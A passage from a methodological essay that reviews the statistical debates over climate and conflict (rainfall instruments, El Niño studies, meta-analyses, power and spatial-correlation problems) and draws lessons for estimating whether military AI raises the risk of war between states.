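One lag may also be too few. *Does climate change cause conflict*, from the International Growth Centre, an economics research network, points out that armed groups need time to recruit and organise, and that the violence may break out far from the original shock. A study of military AI that takes years to deploy would need more lags than a study of drought, and each extra lag is another effect to estimate from the few conflicts available.

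### Fast changes and slow ones

The panel equation works best with changes that last a year or less, while most people worry about changes that take decades. Hsiang and Burke (2014), in *Climate, conflict, and social stability*, call this the *frequency-identification trade-off*. A study can identify the effect of a rapid change because the society hardly differs before and after it, but over a century of warming the society changes too, which makes the effect of the climate harder to isolate.

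The difficulty shows up clearly if we split what a researcher observes into two parts. Suppose the climate changes between now and a date 100 years away:

observed change in conflict = (effect of the new climate on today's society) + (difference between the future society and today's, both in the new climate)

We want to estimate the first part. The second part is close to zero if the two dates are a year apart, but it may be much larger than the first if the dates are a century apart, and we can't separate the two parts using the data.

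Studies of the distant past let researchers examine slow climate changes. Hsiang and Burke describe one that used Chinese records from 1000 to 1911 and found that cold periods lasting 10 to 100 years coincided with more war and rebellion, and with all five changes of dynasty. They advise caution about such results because China in 1900 was a very different society from China in 1000.

Any two things that rise steadily will be correlated, whether or not one causes the other. Hsiang and Burke therefore accept only studies that remove trends and follow each place through both rises and falls in the suspected cause. Temperature meets this condition easily because a hot year is often followed by a cooler one. AI has so far mostly increased, and a study based only on this increase would fail their test. It would need to include cases in which some states lost access to AI or received it late.

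Reactions to a hot year may not show how decades of warming would affect conflict. The IGC article calls this inference a big leap, because people may adapt to a slow change, and repeated shocks may wear them down. Hsiang and Burke reply that researchers have found links between climate and conflict on every time scale from hours to millennia. I find this only partly reassuring, because the evidence on slow changes comes from the studies with the weakest comparisons.

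### Rainfall as an instrument for income

Some researchers use the weather to study how the economy affects the risk of war. Poor countries have more civil wars, but war also makes countries poorer. Investors may leave when they expect a war, so the threat of war may cause a slump before the fighting starts.

*Economic Shocks and Civil Conflict* (Miguel, Satyanath and Sergenti, 2004) uses rainfall to isolate the effect of income on civil conflict in sub-Saharan Africa, because rainfall changes income there and no government or rebel group can influence it. The median country in the region irrigates only 1% of its cropland, so a dry year cuts national income. The data cover 41 countries from 1981 to 1999, or 743 country-years, and a civil conflict with at least 25 battle deaths was under way in 27% of those country-years. Burke and colleagues credit this study with bringing the panel approach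 into research on conflict.

The method has two stages. The first estimates how much rainfall affects economic growth, using this year's and last year's change in rainfall, plus a fixed effect and a time trend for each country. The second estimates how conflict responds to the part of growth that rainfall predicts, and ignores the rest, which war or the fear of war might have caused.

In a year when rainfall was 20% higher than the year before, growth was about 1 percentage point higher, and the chance of conflict a year later was about 2.4 points lower. Dividing the change in conflict by the change in growth gives a rough estimate that each point of growth lowers the chance of conflict by 2.4 or 2.5 points, and the full calculation gives 2.55. At that rate, a five-point fall in growth would raise the chance of conflict the following year by more than 12 points, nearly half the average chance.

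This estimate is very uncertain. Its standard error is 1.10, so a 95% interval for the effect of a five-point fall runs from about 2 points to about 24. Rainfall is also a weak instrument because it explains little of the variation in growth. Econometricians measure this with the *F*-statistic and commonly want at least 10, but here it was 4.5. The estimate divides by rainfall's effect on growth, so it can be far off when that effect is small and uncertain.

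An ordinary regression with the same fixed effects found no significant link between growth and conflict. Miguel and colleagues suspect that errors in African income statistics hid the link and that using rainfall avoids those errors. But they admit that some of their results cast doubt on this explanation.

The headline result also counts years in which a conflict continued, not only the year it began. When Miguel and colleagues looked only at the start of conflicts, they had 555 country-years and 38 new conflicts. Growth still appeared to reduce the risk, but the effect of the current year's growth was significant only at the 10% level, and the effect of the previous year's growth was not significant. The evidence on what starts conflicts, which is the question for AI, is therefore weaker than the evidence on how many are under way.

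Miguel and colleagues checked the design with a *placebo test*, which runs the same analysis where no effect is possible. Next year's rain can't change this year's economy, and when they added it to the first stage, its coefficient was 0.001 with a standard error of 0.019. Next year's rain also had no link with this year's conflict. The test would be harder to interpret for AI, because a state can start a preventive war over AI that its rival does not yet have, so even a sound study could fail the test.

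The design also assumes that rain affects conflict only through economic growth, which is called the exclusion restriction. Miguel and colleagues considered several ways this could be false. Floods might wash out roads and stop troops from reaching rebels, but that would make wet years more violent, and the data show the opposite. Heavy rain might make it too hard for either side to fight, but they found no significant link between rainfall and the length of usable roads. Dry years might also be hotter, and heat might make people more aggressive, but the one-year delay between drought and conflict makes this explanation less likely. They concluded that rain's other effects on conflict were probably small, but they could not rule them out.

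Ten years later, after research had linked the weather to health, migration and much else, Burke and colleagues found it increasingly hard to defend the restriction that weather affects conflict only through income. They now estimate the total effect of weather on conflict through all channels, which economists call the *reduced form*. This doesn't show how much of the effect came through income, but it allows for other channels. Rainfall also became a weaker instrument because it had less effect on growth after 2000, as Satyanath and Miguel (2011) acknowledge in *Re-examining Economic Shocks and Civil Conflict*.

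Miguel and colleagues also tested something close to amplification by asking whether a slump raised the risk of conflict more in countries that were less democratic, poorer, more mountainous or more ethnically divided. They found no significant difference. Their estimates for ethnic division were too imprecise to be very informative, and most of the countries were poor and undemocratic, so there was little contrast in income or democracy. Testing whether AI has a larger effect on hostile pairs of states would require the same kind of comparison, which needs more data than estimating an average effect.

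### El Niño and its uneven reach

Local weather is an imperfect stand-in for climate change because it varies from place to place, while a global change reaches many countries at once and may disrupt trade and food prices everywhere. Since a year effect would remove anything that affected all countries equally, researchers can study a global shock only if it affects some places more than others.

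El Niño is such a shock. Every few years the surface of the eastern tropical Pacific becomes unusually warm, and most of the tropics turn hotter and drier. In the opposite phase, La Niña, the same waters become unusually cool. Hsiang, Meng and Cane (2011), in *Civil conflicts are associated with the global climate*, used this cycle as a natural experiment, in these steps:

1. They divided the world into small areas and marked each one as exposed if its temperature rose with that of the Pacific in at least three months of the year.
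2. They classed a country as exposed if more than half its population in 2000 lived in exposed areas, and as weakly affected otherwise.
3. For each group and each year from 1950 to 2004, they calculated the share of countries in which a new civil conflict began. A conflict counted if it killed more than 25 people in battle and had been inactive for at least two years.
4. They compared that share with the temperature of the Pacific from May to December, because El Niño usually develops after April.

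In the exposed countries, the yearly risk of a new conflict was 3% in La Niña years and 6% in El Niño years. In the other countries, it stayed at 2%. An unrelated world event that coincided with El Niño should have raised the risk in both groups. The timing also fits an effect of El Niño. For the roughly half of conflicts whose starting month is known, the risk was similar in El Niño and La Niña years early in the year and diverged only once El Niño or La Niña was under way.

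Each degree of warming in the Pacific raised the risk of conflict by 0.81 percentage points in exposed countries (standard error 0.32) and by 0.04 points in the others (standard error 0.31). Only the first estimate is clearly different from zero, but the gap between them is less certain. If their errors are independent, the gap of 0.77 points has a standard error of about 0.45, which leaves it just short of significance at the usual 5% level. Events that affect both groups in the same year would probably make that standard error smaller.

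The study has nearly 4,000 country-years for the exposed group but only one Pacific temperature per year, so it really has just 54 observations of El Niño and La Niña. A study of AI would have the same problem if it used a worldwide event, such as the release of a powerful model, because adding more countries would not add more releases.

Hsiang and colleagues estimate that the El Niño cycle may have played a part in 48 conflicts, or 21% of all civil conflicts in the period they studied. This figure depends on their assumption that without the cycle, the risk of conflict in exposed countries would have stayed at 3%, the level in La Niña years, when the risk is lowest. If the baseline were an average year instead, the extra conflicts in El Niño years and the reduction in La Niña years would roughly cancel out. The researchers also found signs that about 40% of the conflicts linked to the cycle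 would have happened later anyway, though this estimate was not statistically significant.

Poor countries responded most strongly to El Niño. Hsiang and colleagues could not tell whether poverty made countries sensitive to it, sensitivity had kept them poor, or something else caused both. Similarly, if researchers found that AI raised the risk of conflict most among hostile pairs of states, they could not be sure that hostility was the reason.

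A *shift-share design* multiplies a shock common to all places by each place's prior sensitivity to it. The 2011 study used only two levels of sensitivity. Later studies measure it more finely, and their results are more mixed. *Climate, Crops, and Postharvest Conflict* (2023) divides land into small cells, counts violent incidents by month, and multiplies the strength of El Niño by how much it affects each cell's growing season and by the cell's area of cropland. It finds that El Niño reduces conflict in exposed farming areas. This need not contradict the 2011 study, which counted new civil conflicts by year in whole countries. The same shock can appear to raise or lower violence depending on what researchers count and where.

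In May 2026 a team led by Tyler Bagwell of Rice University published a larger study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Table.Media's *Climate fluctuations* (2026) reports that the study covers 555 armed conflicts from 1950 to 2023. Earlier datasets mostly located conflicts by country. According to Rice University's *Climate patterns may shape where violent conflict risks are amplified*, two students searched news reports in several languages to find where and when each conflict began. The team could then check whether each one began in a place that El Niño makes drier, makes wetter, or hardly affects.

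Another study also found a higher risk of conflict in El Niño years than in La Niña years, according to the abstract in WashU's *Diana O’Brien Co-Authors a New Article*. The risk rose in places that El Niño makes drier, with little evidence of an increase in places it makes wetter. The study also found that both phases of the Indian Ocean Dipole, a similar climate cycle, raised the risk in the Horn of Africa and Southeast Asia. An equation that assumed one phase raised the risk and the other lowered it would have averaged the two effects and might have found nothing.

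Beyond some baseline level, the risk of conflict also did not rise in proportion to El Niño exposure. This suggests a threshold, though the evidence for one changed with the size of the areas the team compared. Most shift-share studies assume that doubling exposure doubles the effect. If AI matters only once a state has automated a critical step, such as launch warning, that assumption would hide the effect among states with a little AI and lead to wrong estimates for those with a lot.

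Frederi Viens, a statistician on the team, told Rice University that they could not say definitively that climate causes conflict, only that some climate patterns change the probability of conflict. Justin Mankin, another team member, said in Inside Climate News' *Some Climate Shocks Can Increase the Likelihood of War* that political, economic and demographic conditions matter far more than climate.

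### Pooling the studies

A single study of rare events is seldom conclusive, so researchers combine many in a *meta-analysis*. The crudest way is to count results, which gives a small, noisy study the same weight as a large, precise one. Hsiang and Burke's 2014 review included 40 studies that ran formal tests. Of these, 31 found a large and significant link between climate and conflict, eight could rule out neither a large effect nor zero effect, and one ruled out a large effect.

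In their 2015 review, Burke and colleagues instead assumed that each study *j* has its own true effect, *β*(*j*), drawn from a normal distribution with mean *μ* and standard deviation *τ*. (This *μ* is unrelated to the place effect.) The mean is the effect that settings have in common, and *τ* is how much the effect varies between them. They weighted each study in proportion to 1/(*s*² + *τ*²), where *s* is its standard error.

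Suppose one study finds that heat raises conflict by 5%, with a standard error of 1, and another finds 30%, with a standard error of 10. If the true effect were the same everywhere, *τ*, the standard deviation of true effects between places, would be zero. The precise study would then count a hundred times as much as the other, and the average would be about 5%. If *τ* were 14.4, the value Burke and colleagues estimated for temperature and conflict between groups, the precise study would count only about 1.5 times as much, and the average would be about 15%. When effects differ this much between places, a precise study of one place reveals little about the others.

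Burke and colleagues also made it harder for researchers to pick their best results. They reran 24 studies from the original data, and the original researchers reran five more for them, all with the same equation and with both current and lagged climate. For heat and conflict between groups, the spread of 14.4 percentage points is larger than the average effect of 11.3%, and about a tenth of the effects their model predicts for particular settings are below zero. Heat may therefore reduce conflict in some places even though it increases conflict on average. For rainfall the average effect was 3.5%, with a spread of 3.1 percentage points, and for all climate variables together it was 4.5%.

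They also looked for signs that journals had published only the striking results. If the effect is real, larger studies should produce stronger statistical evidence. If researchers search until a result is statistically significant, the strength of the evidence should not depend on study size. Across 40 estimates, larger studies did produce stronger evidence, but the increase was smaller than theory predicts for a real effect, so some selective reporting may remain.

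*New Evidence on the Economics of Climate and Conflict*, a 2024 update by Burke, Ferguson, Hsiang and Miguel covering 80 studies, found smaller but still highly significant effects. It also showed that results can change with the size of the areas and the length of the periods researchers use. A later article, *Climate change and conflict* by Burke, Hsiang and Miguel, estimated that the climate change expected by 2050 would raise group conflict by 4.9% to 9.8% and violence between individuals by 3.8% to 7.6%.

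These figures can't be compared directly with the earlier 11.3%, which was for one standard deviation of heat. The range for 2050 is for a change of two to four standard deviations, so the new estimate is only about 2.5% per standard deviation. The closest earlier figure is probably the 4.5% for all climate variables, which would mean the estimate has fallen by almost half.

| Meta-analysis | Studies | Group conflict, per standard deviation | Violence between individuals, per standard deviation |
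|---|---|---|---|
| Hsiang and colleagues, 2013 | 60 | 14% (median) | 4% (median) |
| Burke and colleagues, 2015, temperature | 55 | 11.3% | 2.4% |
| Burke and colleagues, 2015, all climate variables | 55 | 4.5% | 1.2% |
| *New Evidence*, 2024 | 80 | About 2.5% | About 1.9% |

With 33 militarized disputes a year, a comparison of the world before and after AI would need nearly 400 years of data to reliably detect whether AI had raised the rate by 2.5%. Climate researchers can detect effects this small because the weather changes in thousands of places every year, and because they can count riots and murders as well as wars.

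## What the disputes over climate and conflict were about

Many political scientists rejected these estimates. From 2010, a group centred on the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) argued that the evidence for a link between climate and conflict was weak, and the researchers who had reported the link published replies. The two sides argued mostly about method, and anyone who estimates AI's effect on conflict will face the same objections.

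### Hot years and African civil war

Burke, Miguel and colleagues (*Warming Increases Risk of Civil War in Africa*, 2009) found that civil war in sub-Saharan Africa was more likely in warmer years. They combined this with climate models and projected about 60% more armed conflict by 2030, or 390,000 extra battle deaths if future wars were as deadly as recent ones. Their data covered 889 country-years from 1981 to 2002. They used fixed effects and time trends, and counted a country as at war in any year when a conflict caused more than 1,000 battle deaths.

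Buhaug (2010), in *Climate Not to Blame for African Civil Wars*, tried many other models and other measures of drought, heat and civil war, and concluded that climate predicts armed conflict poorly. Some of these models left out the fixed effects. Others controlled for the previous year's income, included smaller wars, or counted only the year a war began.

Burke, Dykema and colleagues (2010) replied in *Climate and Civil War* that hot countries are on average poorer and less democratic than cool ones, so a model without fixed effects mixes the effect of heat with those of poverty and bad government. They also objected to controlling for income, because heat and the fear of war can both change it. Both objections were right, and a robustness test should not remove a result's protection against confounders.

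*Climate robustly linked to African civil war* (2010), a journal reply to Buhaug, reports a less solid result than its title suggests. With Buhaug's preferred climate data and fixed effects, the effect of heat was about twice as large as in the 2009 study. With the original climate data and updated conflict data, the effect of the current year's heat shrank slightly and was significant only at the 10% level.

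The two sides also disagreed about what to count, and neither was wrong. Buhaug preferred to record the year a conflict began, if it eventually killed 1,000 people. Burke and colleagues were more interested in when a small war became a large one, because a bad harvest may push more people to join an existing rebellion, so they dated the onset of a large war to the year it first passed 1,000 deaths. If a rebellion began in 1990 and passed that mark in 1993, Buhaug would date its onset to 1990 and Burke and colleagues would date it to 1993.

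When Burke and colleagues lowered the threshold to 25 deaths, they too found a weaker link with temperature, so their evidence is more about how wars grow than how they begin. They also found more conflict in wetter years, although a 2004 study by Miguel and colleagues, which two of Burke's team had co-written, had linked better rain to less conflict.

Both sides agreed that the link had weakened. For 2003–2008, Burke and colleagues could not distinguish the effect of climate from zero. African incomes grew six times as fast in those years as in 1981–2002, and the average country's score on a 21-point scale of democracy rose by more than four points. They thought these changes might explain the weaker link but could not be sure. The projection for 2030 had assumed that African countries would keep responding to heat as they had before 2002. An estimate of AI's effect could go out of date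 even faster, because both the technology and its military uses are changing.

### When two studies really disagree

The effects in Buhaug's models were often not statistically significant, which Buhaug took as evidence against the 2009 result. Hsiang and Meng (2014), in *Reconciling disagreement over climate–conflict results in Africa*, objected that Buhaug had used the wrong tests or none at all. To show that two studies disagree, a researcher has to test the difference between their estimates.

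Suppose one study finds that heat raises the risk of war by 10% and another finds 5%, both with a standard error of 4 points. The first estimate is 2.5 standard errors from zero and the second is 1.25, so only the first is significant. But the estimates differ by 5 points, and if their errors are independent, that difference has a standard error of √(4² + 4²), or 5.7, so the second study has not overturned the first.

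In practice the errors were not independent, because both studies used many of the same countries and years. Hsiang and Meng therefore converted the different measures of conflict to a common scale and estimated the two models together, using a method that allows for the overlap. They found no grounds in Buhaug's results for rejecting the original estimate.

O'Loughlin, Linke and Witmer (2014), in *Modeling and Data Choices Sway Conclusions about Climate-Conflict Links*, replied that this made the 2009 estimate a benchmark merely because it came first. They had a point, because if the study that found 5% had come first, the study that found 10% would have failed to overturn it by the same test. Showing that two estimates are compatible doesn't show which model is better. Buhaug's reply that year was titled "Concealing agreements over climate-conflict results", and by then the two sides did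 agree that the link was weaker for small wars and after 2002, and that climate was never the only cause.

The argument over models has since moved to how errors are distributed, which neither side had stressed. Most climate studies use a linear model, whose significance tests assume that errors follow a bell curve. Conflict data don't fit that assumption, because most months have no conflict and a few have many. *A Multilevel Bayesian Approach to Climate-Fueled Migration and Conflict*, by Palandri, Concha Larrauri and colleagues, reanalysed a 2014 study of Somalia that covered 18 regions over 156 months. It kept the study's natural experiment and its fixed effects for region and month, but replaced the bell curve with a negative binomial distribution, which suits counts with many zeros. The effects of heat and drought were no longer significant.

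Palandri and colleagues then let the effect vary by region and drew the estimates for regions with little data towards the average, a technique called *partial pooling*. Longer droughts were associated with more conflict in only a few southern regions, and with less conflict or no clear change elsewhere. Two northern regions had only one and four conflicts in the whole period, so their estimates were very uncertain. Most of the change from the 2014 result came from the new distribution rather than the pooling. Some of it may come from the difference in scale, since the linear model measures added conflicts and the new one measures percentage changes. The study uses one dataset from one country, but it keeps the protection against confounders, so the main objection to Buhaug's models doesn't apply.

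Many researchers now expect climate to matter mainly where other conditions already favour violence. *The impacts of climate change on violent conflict risk*, a review of causal pathways, notes that studies that account for such conditions tend to find stronger support for a link. Michelini (2025), in *Drought impacts on armed conflict primarily explained by pre-existing conflict risk*, attributes most of drought's effect to pre-existing risk. The claim that AI amplifies existing tensions is similar, and such claims are hard to test. A researcher whose work was part of the 2013 meta-analysis wrote on the political science blog Duck of Minerva that isolating how governance changes the effect of climate was "pretty much hopeless" with this kind of data, because conflict, and even the expectation of it, changes governance. Conflict and the expectation of it also change hostility between states,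 so it is hard to isolate how hostility changes the effect of AI.

### Many rows, few conflicts

Researchers can get more data from the same wars by dividing the map more finely. In a study of African civil wars published around 2012, Theisen, Holtermann and Buhaug split the continent into 10,671 squares about 55 km wide and followed each one from 1960 to 2004. They found no direct, short-term link between drought and the start of civil wars.

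In *Analysis of Statistical Power Reconciles Drought-Conflict Results in Africa*, Hsiang, Burke and colleagues (2015) showed how little this result could rule out. The data had 363,811 rows, one for each square in each year, but only 59 of them contained the start of a conflict. Theisen and colleagues had tried 21 measures of drought. The data were consistent with a 50% rise in risk for 19 of these measures and with a doubling for 14, and they ruled out a 10% rise for only one. Hsiang and colleagues calculated that the study would have needed 51.4 million rows to detect a 10% rise reliably. At the same rate of conflict, those rows would contain the starts of more than 8,000 conflicts.

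They also simulated data in which rainfall raised the risk of conflict by 10% per standard deviation, and ran the same kind of analysis on it. The analysis detected the effect only 5.4% of the time, barely more than the 5% of the time that such a test would report an effect that doesn't exist. This figure is probably too low, because they added a lot of random noise to each square's risk and then marked the 59 highest values as conflicts, which shrinks a 10% effect on risk to less than 1% in the conflicts themselves. A standard calculation for 59 conflicts gives a standard error of about 13%, which means roughly an 11% chance of detecting a 10% effect. That is still far below the usual target of 80%, which would take about 860 conflicts.

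Burke and colleagues' 2009 study had 889 rows, so the finer map multiplied the rows by about 400 without adding any wars. A study of AI could make the same mistake by using a row for each pair of states in each month instead of each year, which would give it twelve times as many rows but no more conflict onsets.

### Averaging unlike studies

The dispute grew when Hsiang, Burke and Miguel pooled the literature in 2013 and reported that each standard deviation of climate change raised conflict between groups by 11.1%. Buhaug, Nordkvelle and colleagues (2014), in *One effect to rule them all?*, a comment signed by 26 researchers, raised three objections:

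- **Overlap.** Of the 22 studies of modern conflict between groups, 19 included African countries, and more than half of these covered only sub-Saharan Africa after 1980. Studies that draw on the same wars are not independent evidence, so the average looks more precise than it is.
- **Unlike effects.** The studies ranged from land invasions without violence to riots and civil wars, from heat waves to El Niño, and from single towns to the whole world. Buhaug and colleagues compared this to averaging the prices of apples and oranges.
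- **Selection.** Only Miguel and colleagues' 2004 study represented the effect of rainfall on civil war at the level of countries, although several later studies had reached other conclusions. The pooled data also included only one climate measure from each study, often the one with the strongest effect.

Buhaug and colleagues then redid the analysis for civil conflicts alone, with all the main climate measures and always with the previous year's climate. The average effect fell to 3.5%, and the effects ranged from large decreases to large increases.

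Hsiang, Burke and Miguel (2014) answered each objection in *Reconciling climate-conflict meta-analyses*. They had already tested for overlap between studies by assuming a correlation of 0.7 between every pair, higher than the 0.6 that Buhaug and colleagues had found in one case, and the average effect stayed statistically significant. To the objection that effects differed between studies, they replied that their method allowed each study its own true effect, and that the spread of these effects was about two-thirds of the average.

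To check how sensitive their average was to selection, they took the result furthest below it, from the study of African squares by Theisen and colleagues, and added copies of it to stand in for studies they might have missed. Five copies lowered the average to 10.4% and twenty to 8.2%. It took more than 80 before they could no longer reject the hypothesis of no effect. But pooled averages give little weight to imprecise studies, and a year later the same three researchers argued that this study was too imprecise to detect a plausible effect. The figure of 80 probably reflects how little each copy counted as much as how many missing studies it would take to change the conclusion.

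They also reported mistakes in Buhaug and colleagues' calculation. A search for the variable name "TI" failed to match "ti", for example, which dropped a large temperature effect from the analysis. They corrected the mistakes and published several new versions:

| Version | All climate measures | Temperature only |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 2013 | 11.1% | 13.2% |
| Buhaug and colleagues, previous year's climate | 3.5% | |
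| Same choices, corrected by Hsiang and colleagues | 3.9% (standard error 1.7) | 6.0% (3.0) |
| Current year's climate only | 10.0% (1.8) | |
| Current and previous year added together | 4.1% (1.7) | 11.2% (3.7) |

Hsiang and colleagues read the last row as agreeing with their original result, which is fair for temperature. But for all climate measures together, 4.1% is much closer to Buhaug and colleagues' 3.5% than to 11.1%. The effects of the current year (10.0%) and previous year (3.9%) also don't add up to 4.1%, which suggests that the average depends heavily on which estimates go into each version and how they are weighted.

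The two sides had similar averages and disagreed mostly about the range around them. Buhaug and colleagues gave the range that contains most studies' effects, while Hsiang and colleagues gave the range that probably contains the average itself. Hsiang and colleagues illustrated the difference with a sample of 100 people whose ages are spread evenly from 1 to 100. The average age is 50.5, and the 95% interval for that average runs from 44.7 to 56.3. Having very young and very old people in the sample does not mean the average might be 4 or 96.

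They were right that only the narrow interval can test whether the average effect is zero. But predicting the effect of heat in one particular country requires the wide interval, which ran from a 7.8% fall in conflict to a 40.1% rise in the 2013 analysis. A pooled estimate for AI would have the same limits. It might show convincingly that AI raises the risk of conflict on average, but we could still infer little from it about China and the United States.

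Buhaug and Nordkvelle (2014) replied again, conceding a minor coding error and saying that they could have explained some of their changes better, but they stood by their objection to the pooling. Burke and colleagues' 2015 review addressed part of the complaint that the pooled studies weren't comparable, because it ran most of its studies through the same equation. The averages for all climate measures in that review and its 2024 update were also much closer to Buhaug and colleagues' 3.5% than to the original 11.1%. By 2019 Burke and Buhaug both served on an expert panel that judged the evidence together.

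### Rain, dams and riots

Rainfall can serve as an instrument for income only if it affects conflict only through income. Sarsons (2015), in *Rainfall and conflict*, tested this in India, where some districts lie downstream of irrigation dams. Farmers there can water their crops in a dry year, so their incomes depend much less on rain.

If rain affected riots only through income, it should have mattered much less in districts downstream of dams. For example, if a drought cuts income by 5% in an ordinary district and by 1% downstream of a dam, its effect on riots downstream should be about a fifth as large. Sarsons found that rain predicted riots just as strongly in both kinds of district, so some of its effect must have come through something other than income.

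Sarsons's test also has a weakness, since dams may change more than farmers' incomes. A drought in a neighbouring district could also raise food prices or send migrants downstream, which would still be an effect of income, though not the income of the downstream farmers. But rainfall could also affect conflict in ways that don't involve income. A post on the World Bank's Development Impact blog suggests that bad weather makes it hard to gather a crowd. *Identifying the impact of rainfall variability on conflicts at the monthly level* reports fewer conflicts involving the state in wet months, possibly because roads flood and fighters can't see far.

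In Indonesia, by contrast, Gatti, Baylis and Crost (2020), in *Can Irrigation Infrastructure Mitigate the Effect of Rainfall Shocks on Conflict?*, found that low rainfall in the growing season cut harvests and increased civil conflict. Irrigation weakened this link, as we would expect if rainfall affects conflict through farming. The Indian study looked at religious riots and the Indonesian one at civil conflict, so rainfall may be a valid instrument for studying one but not the other.

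Economists and political scientists have also used rain as an instrument for much besides income. Richard Nielsen, who publicised Sarsons's test in the blog post *Rainfall*, described such follow-up studies as a "cottage industry". Mellon, in *Rain, rain, go away*, reviewed 289 studies that used weather and found 194 variables that researchers had linked to it. Each study assumes that weather affects the outcome through only one variable, but any of the other 193 could be another route. A variable linked to weather invalidates a study only if it also affects the outcome, so Mellon calculated how large the violations of this assumption might be. Many were large enough to overturn existing results.

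The damage from a second route depends on how strongly the instrument moves the suspected cause, because the estimate divides by that effect:

estimate = true effect + (effect through other routes) / (instrument's effect on the cause)

Suppose a drought raises the risk of conflict by half a point through some route other than income. If it also cuts growth by 2 points, the estimated effect of each point of growth is off by 0.25 points of risk. If it cuts growth by only 0.2 points, the estimate is off by 2.5 points, about as large as the effect that Miguel and colleagues reported. Rain is a weak instrument for African growth, so even a minor second route can badly bias the estimate.

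Most events that could serve as an instrument for AI would face the same objection as weather. A ban on exports of advanced chips, for example, may anger the country it targets, which could affect conflict regardless of the ban's effect on AI. A researcher could estimate the ban's total effect on conflict, as climate researchers now do for weather, but that would not isolate the effect of AI.

### Why neighbouring places are not separate evidence

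A storm or drought usually covers many districts at once. If each one covers a hundred, data from 2,000 districts contain far fewer than 2,000 independent tests of whether weather affects conflict. Conflict and its other causes also spread across borders and change gradually over time, so a regional trend in conflict can match a regional weather pattern by chance.

Lind (2015), in *Spurious Weather Effects*, simulated data with these features and no real effect of rain. A standard test should then give a false positive 5% of the time, but in the worst cases it did so 99% of the time. Lind also ran a placebo test on real Norwegian data, using rain on days without an election to predict turnout. Rain on those days can't have kept anyone from voting, yet the distribution of the estimates was far from what statistical theory predicts.

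A simple case shows how error rates get so high. Suppose the districts form regions of *m* districts each. Let *a* be the correlation in weather between two districts in the same region, and *b* the correlation in everything else that affects conflict there. The true variance of the estimated effect is then larger than the standard formula says by about this factor:

1 + (*m* − 1) × *a* × *b*

With 100 districts per region, *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 0.2, the factor is 10.9, so the true standard error is 3.3 times the reported one. A test that should give a false alarm 5% of the time would give one about 55% of the time. This error arises only when both correlations are present. If the other causes of conflict were independent between districts, for example, *b* would be zero and the standard formula would be correct.

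Lind suggests controlling for smooth trends across space and time. Many researchers instead use standard errors that allow for correlation between nearby places. The 2014 Somalia study allowed for correlation between places up to 263 km apart and over periods of up to four months. Palandri and colleagues caution that such corrections work only if the researcher specifies the pattern of correlation correctly and has enough data.

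For AI, geographic distance is a poor guide to that pattern. States that belong to the same alliance or buy from the same company will probably get similar systems at about the same time. If all 32 members of NATO adopted one planning system in the same year, that single event would make 496 pairs of states more exposed. The United States belongs to 194 of the world's 18,915 pairs, so one decision in Washington can change the exposure of all 194.

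### Where researchers look

Researchers tend to study places that have had conflicts, which can create an apparent link between climate and conflict where none exists. Suppose six of ten countries that had civil wars had a drought beforehand. Someone who studied only those ten might conclude that drought causes war, even if 60% of peaceful countries had a drought too.

The climate evidence comes mainly from Africa, and Burke and colleagues noted in 2010 that data from countries outside Africa seemed to show little effect of climate on civil war. This concentration matters a great deal if the pooled average is treated as a law of human behaviour, though it matters less for questions about Africa alone.

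Fixed effects do not remove this bias and can make it worse. In fixed-effects models that estimate percentage changes, a place that never had a conflict contributes nothing to the estimate, because a percentage change from zero is undefined. Most pairs of states have never fought, so a study of AI that used such a model would drop most pairs and describe only those that have fought. That may be acceptable for a study of amplification, but it would not support a claim that AI makes war more likely everywhere.

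Researchers also study places that have records, and war affects those records. Hsiang and colleagues (2015) note that weather services collected rainfall data in Africa patchily, so the "high-resolution" figures for most conflict zones were interpolated from distant measurements. Schultz and Mankin (2018) question whether climate variables are independent of conflict, since a war can close the weather stations that record temperature. The equivalent problem for AI is larger, because a state that expects to fight has strong reasons to hide its systems or exaggerate them.

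Ide, Koren and Derrick (2026) compiled new data on social conflict in Fiji, Solomon Islands and Vanuatu for *Climate-related disasters and temperature extremes are not associated with conflict risk*. These countries are highly vulnerable to climate change and have had episodes of political instability, but researchers had mostly ignored the region. Neither disasters nor extreme temperatures noticeably changed the risk of conflict, even in the major cities, where many expected the most conflict. Ide and colleagues suggest that these countries may be more resilient than people assume.

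The Pacific result is useful evidence against a universal effect, but three small countries can't establish that there is none. The study of African squares also found no effect, but its data were consistent with a 50% rise in risk. Whether the Pacific result shows resilience depends on how large an effect its data could have ruled out.

### Rules for any study of this kind

Both sides of these disputes broke some of the following rules, and neither has given a good argument against them.

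1. **Define the conflict first.** Before seeing any results, decide whether the study concerns the start of conflicts or their growth, which threshold of deaths to use and how long a delay to allow. Then publish the results for the other reasonable choices as well.
2. **Compare each pair of states with itself.** Keep the fixed effects, and don't control for anything that AI, war or the fear of war may have changed.
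3. **Use a model that fits rare events.** Check that it predicts about as many years without conflict as the data contain.
4. **Count conflicts, not rows.** Report the smallest effect the study could have detected, and don't describe a result as "no effect" if the data are consistent with a large one.
5. **Test disagreements directly.** If a new study of AI finds no significant effect and an older one did, compare the two estimates before saying that they conflict.
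6. **Look for every route from an instrument to war.** If other routes remain plausible, report the total effect of the event and don't attribute it to AI.
7. **Find out how many independent changes in AI there were.** Calculate the uncertainty from that number, and run the analysis on false dates or false exposures to see how often it reports an effect.
8. **Give the spread as well as the average.** Avoid counting the same wars in several studies as separate evidence, and show how much the effect varies between settings.
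9. **Include the peaceful cases.** A study needs hostile pairs of states that acquired AI and did not fight, and it should say which pairs its estimate describes.

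## Climate shocks and conflict between states

Nearly all the studies behind these disputes concern violence inside countries. *The impacts of climate change on violent conflict risk* covers only violence within states, because earlier researchers judged climate less likely to cause wars between them. Von Uexkull and Buhaug (2021), in *Security implications of climate change*, found little research on interstate conflict beyond the question of shared rivers. The El Niño study that Rice University publicised in 2026 measures the risk of conflict in a place, not between two states, and *The Climate–Security Nexus in Interstate Relations* (2026), a preprint from July, concludes that quantitative research has largely overlooked relations between states. The few studies of interstate conflict are still the closest precedent for a study of AI, because each required a definition of what it means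 for a pair of countries to be exposed to something.

### Claims to land, sea and rivers

Schmidt, Lee and Mitchell (2021), in *Climate bones of contention*, studied diplomatic claims, in which one government officially disputes another's right to a territory, a stretch of sea or a river. Their data cover the Western Hemisphere and Europe from 1901 to 2001. They thought unusual weather might lead to such claims by making resources scarce or future supplies harder to predict. For example, Bolivia's rainfall had declined and become more variable before it began its dispute with Chile over the Lauca River in 1939.

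They measured volatility, meaning short-term variance in rainfall or temperature, and also how far each year departed from what was normal for that country:

deviation(*i*, *t*) = (rainfall(*i*, *t*) − average rainfall(*i*)) / standard deviation of rainfall(*i*)

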